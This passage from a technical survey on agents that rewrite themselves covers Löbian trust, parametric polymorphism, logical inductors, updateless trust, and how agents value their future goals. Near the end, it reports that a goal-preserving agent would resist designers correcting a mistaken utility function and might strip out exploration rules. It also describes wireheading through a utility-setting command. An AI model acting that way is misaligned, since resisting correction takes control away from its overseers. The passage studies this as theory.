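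Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths. Each theory proves that the next is reliable about statements that something holds at every time, where a program can check whether it holds at any given time. An example is "for every t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". An agent can use this sequence to justify any number of rewrites.

The restriction excludes "someone will press the button eventually", since no check up to a given time could refute it. Comparisons of expected utility meet the restriction if later rewards count for less. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and the rewards at successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, all later rewards together can add at most 1/1,024. The claim that one plan is at least as good as another then means that no finite calculation, with an allowance for the remaining steps,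 ever shows that the first plan is worse. This works if a program can compute the utilities and weights exactly.

With parametric polymorphism, which also goes back to Fallenstein, an agent and all its successors can use the same theory. The theory has an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that nobody specifies, and an axiom that stops just short of full trust:

```
if κ > 0 and this theory proves a statement about κ,
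then that statement is true with κ - 1 in place of κ
```

Suppose the agent acts only when it has proved that the next κ steps will be safe. Its successor follows the same rule, so the agent can infer that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps. If installing the successor takes one safe step, the agent has proved that all κ steps are safe, as its rule requires. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor. Gödel's theorem doesn't make this theory inconsistent, because the axiom doesn't apply when κ = 0 and the theory doesn't rule out that case.

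For the same reason, the agent cannot justify putting off pressing the button. If κ is 0, it has no guarantee that its later self's proof is right. But the method suits only goals that can be stated so that lowering κ by one does no harm. The agent also cannot prove that it will be safe forever, though an outside observer who believes that PA proves only truths can conclude this by letting κ be any number.

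In 2014 Kosoy adapted parametric polymorphism to her measure of intelligence. The measure then relied on proofs in a fixed theory, so a program that made its choices using proofs in the same theory could score badly merely because the theory couldn't prove its own reliability. She wrote that combining the two raised questions she did not yet fully understand.

### Trusting one's later probabilities

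Logical inductors replace proofs with probabilities that improve over time. A logical inductor expects its future probability for a sentence to equal its present one on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this is not enough for trust. For example, a reasoner might give a sentence a probability of one half, and expect to become certain of it later if it is false and to reject it if it is true. The expected future probability is still one half, although the reasoner thinks its later self will be wrong either way.

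*Logical Induction* (2016) proves a stronger result. Even if an inductor now considers a sentence unlikely, the probability it gives that sentence, on the condthat it will later put it above 95%, is roughly 95% or more. The inductor thus relies on conclusions it has not reached yet, which the proof-based agent could not do.

This trust has to allow for slight imprecision in what the inductor learns about its later probabilities. Let φ be the sentence "at a certain later time, the inductor will give φ a probability below 0.5", which the diagonal lemma allows. If the later probability is exactly 0.5, then φ is false, so an inductor that learns this should consider φ very unlikely instead of adopting the value 0.5. But if it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it defers to its later self and gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5.

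These guarantees hold in the long run, but an inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. They also concern beliefs, so an agent still needs a way to evaluate actions, including those it won't take. Using probabilities doesn't automatically prevent procrastination either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Christiano and others, runs into the paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based agents do.

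### When an agent has no wish to change itself

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask whether an agent would want to change what its later self does, rather than whether it can prove that its successor is reliable. If it wouldn't, they say that it trusts its later self. They use both of Dai's versions of updateless decision theory and note in a footnote that quines can resolve the circularity in the definitions.

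For the version that chooses a whole policy at once, the proof is short. Suppose a policy includes rewriting the agent so that it later answers "one" to some question. Another policy has the agent answer "one" without the rewrite, so its outward behavior is the same. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behavior are worth the same. So no policy with a rewrite is strictly better than every policy without one. But this agent makes a single choice for all occasions, so it never has to trust a later decision it can't foresee.

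Dai's first version chooses one answer at a time, which is closer to the situation the Vingean principle describes. Suppose that on input x the agent considers an action that would fix its answer to another input, x'. The main proof has five steps:

```
1.  Fixing the answer to x' is worth the same as an outwardly identical
    action that changes nothing, given that the answer to x' would be
    the fixed one anyway.
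2.  That is worth no more than the best pair of answers to x and x'.
3.  The agent expects to do at least that well if its answer to x'
    is "whatever belongs to the best pair".
4.  It is certain that this answer is also the best one for x' alone.
5.  It is certain that it will give the best answer for x' alone.
```

The agent already believes the condition in step 3, by steps 4 and 5, so the condition adds nothing. The agent therefore expects to do at least as well without fixing its answer, and it never has to know what that answer will be.

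Step 4 excludes problems in which separately chosen answers fail to match, such as the coin game that rewards matching answers. The proof also covers only rewrites that change a single answer and don't trigger further rewrites. Step 3 is the most demanding for the agent. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. In effect, the agent's trust in its successors, which could not be proved in T, has become an assumption about the agent's prior.

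*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* finds that errors in step 3 carry over to the conclusion without growing. If the agent underestimates its later answer by 0.01, a rewrite can look better by at most 0.01. But the bound must hold for all the answers a rewrite could change in order to rule out every tempting rewrite.

### Putting the circle in order of time

Some definitions avoid circularity because each step depends only on other steps. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, considers an agent that may want to acquire more computing power. It can't simulate what it would do with more power than it has, at least not in time to act. Hibbard therefore has it learn from its own record:

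```
value of a past action  =  discounted average of the utility received since
model                   =  a short program that accounts well for the agent's
                           observations and for these values
next action             =  the action with the highest value
                           according to the model
```

The agent can learn from this record that more computing power tends to precede higher utility, much as one can predict a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches.

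Hibbard also wants the utility function to depend on the model, because designers care about the world rather than the agent's raw observations. This creates a loop in which the values depend on the utility function, which depends on the model, which depends on the values. Hibbard breaks the loop by calculating utility with a model from an earlier step. At step 100, for example, the agent could use its model from step 99. This requires neither a quine nor a fixed-point theorem, but the agent always judges its actions by a slightly outdated model. Hibbard warns that a utility function based on an approximate model may make the agent behave in ways its designers did not intend.

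Hibbard also replies to the Löbian obstacle. By one estimate the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, so he argues that an agent could use a theory of finitely many objects. Such a theory is consistent and can settle every question by checking all the cases, so Löb's theorem would not apply. But no agent inside the universe could check that many cases, and the proof-based agent was looking for a shorter, general argument. Hibbard considers limits on memory and speed a more serious problem than the logical one.

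A successor may also have different goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ways for an agent to value its future when any action can also change its policy or its utility function:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | changes its goals |
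| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | is indifferent to changes |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | keeps its goals |

In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent uses the command because it will then rate every future as perfect. The realistic agent sees that its later self would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present standard, so it doesn't use the command. The ignorant agent doesn't consider that modifying itself affects its later actions, and may damage itself by accident.

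The realistic definition refers to itself, because a policy's value depends on the policy it installs next, whose value depends on the one after that. But each value depends only on later steps, which count for less and less. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, an outcome 100 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.00003.

Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not change its utility function if it rewrites itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. They prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts optimally by the original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. The theorem covers only situations the agent actually reaches. It also assumes the agent knows the value of every policy it could adopt, so the Löbian obstacle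 never arises.

Keeping its goals also has drawbacks. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the function. If they meant it to revise its utility function as it learns, it will prefer to become an agent that doesn't revise it. It may also remove any rule that makes it explore when exploring lowers its expected utility.

### Leaving the choice to the designer

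Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define the best agent without giving it any special status in the world. The environment stores the agent's program, runs it and may alter it. The only choice is which text to put there at the start:

```
best program  =  the text π1 of at most l bits with the highest V(π1)

V(history)    =  Σ  ρ(next | history) × [weight × utility + V(history, next)]
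                next
```

Here "next" is what the agent's part of the world contains at the next step, and ρ gives its probability. The utility depends on the history up to and including that step. The limit l is the length of the longest program the designers are willing to write. If l is 20, there are about two million candidate programs. Each is an input to V, as the levers were inputs to a known function. The definition therefore never refers to the program it is defining and needs no quine, although the program it selects might use one.

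Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The designer sets the cells in a small square, and the utility is 1 at every step in which a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", is intact. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and the agent might have to learn about its surroundings to achieve this. The agent need not contain a description of its utility function. Its cells may drift away or mix with those around them, so after the start there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the world.

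This definition covers events that a Gödel machine cannot predict, such as a person changing its code, and worlds that react to the text itself. Every program does badly in some of these worlds, so none is best in all of them, and the result depends on ρ. If ρ covers all computable worlds, as AIXI's prior does, no program can compute V exactly.

Orseau and Ring say that only the designer, who writes the initial program, makes a genuine choice. The designer thus has the role that Kosoy gave to the precursor. But designers are also part of the environment, and an agent that writes its own next version is a designer too. Fallenstein and Soares start from this case. Such an agent can apply Orseau and Ring's definition to its candidate successors without circularity, but if it requires a proof before installing one, it faces the Löbian obstacle.
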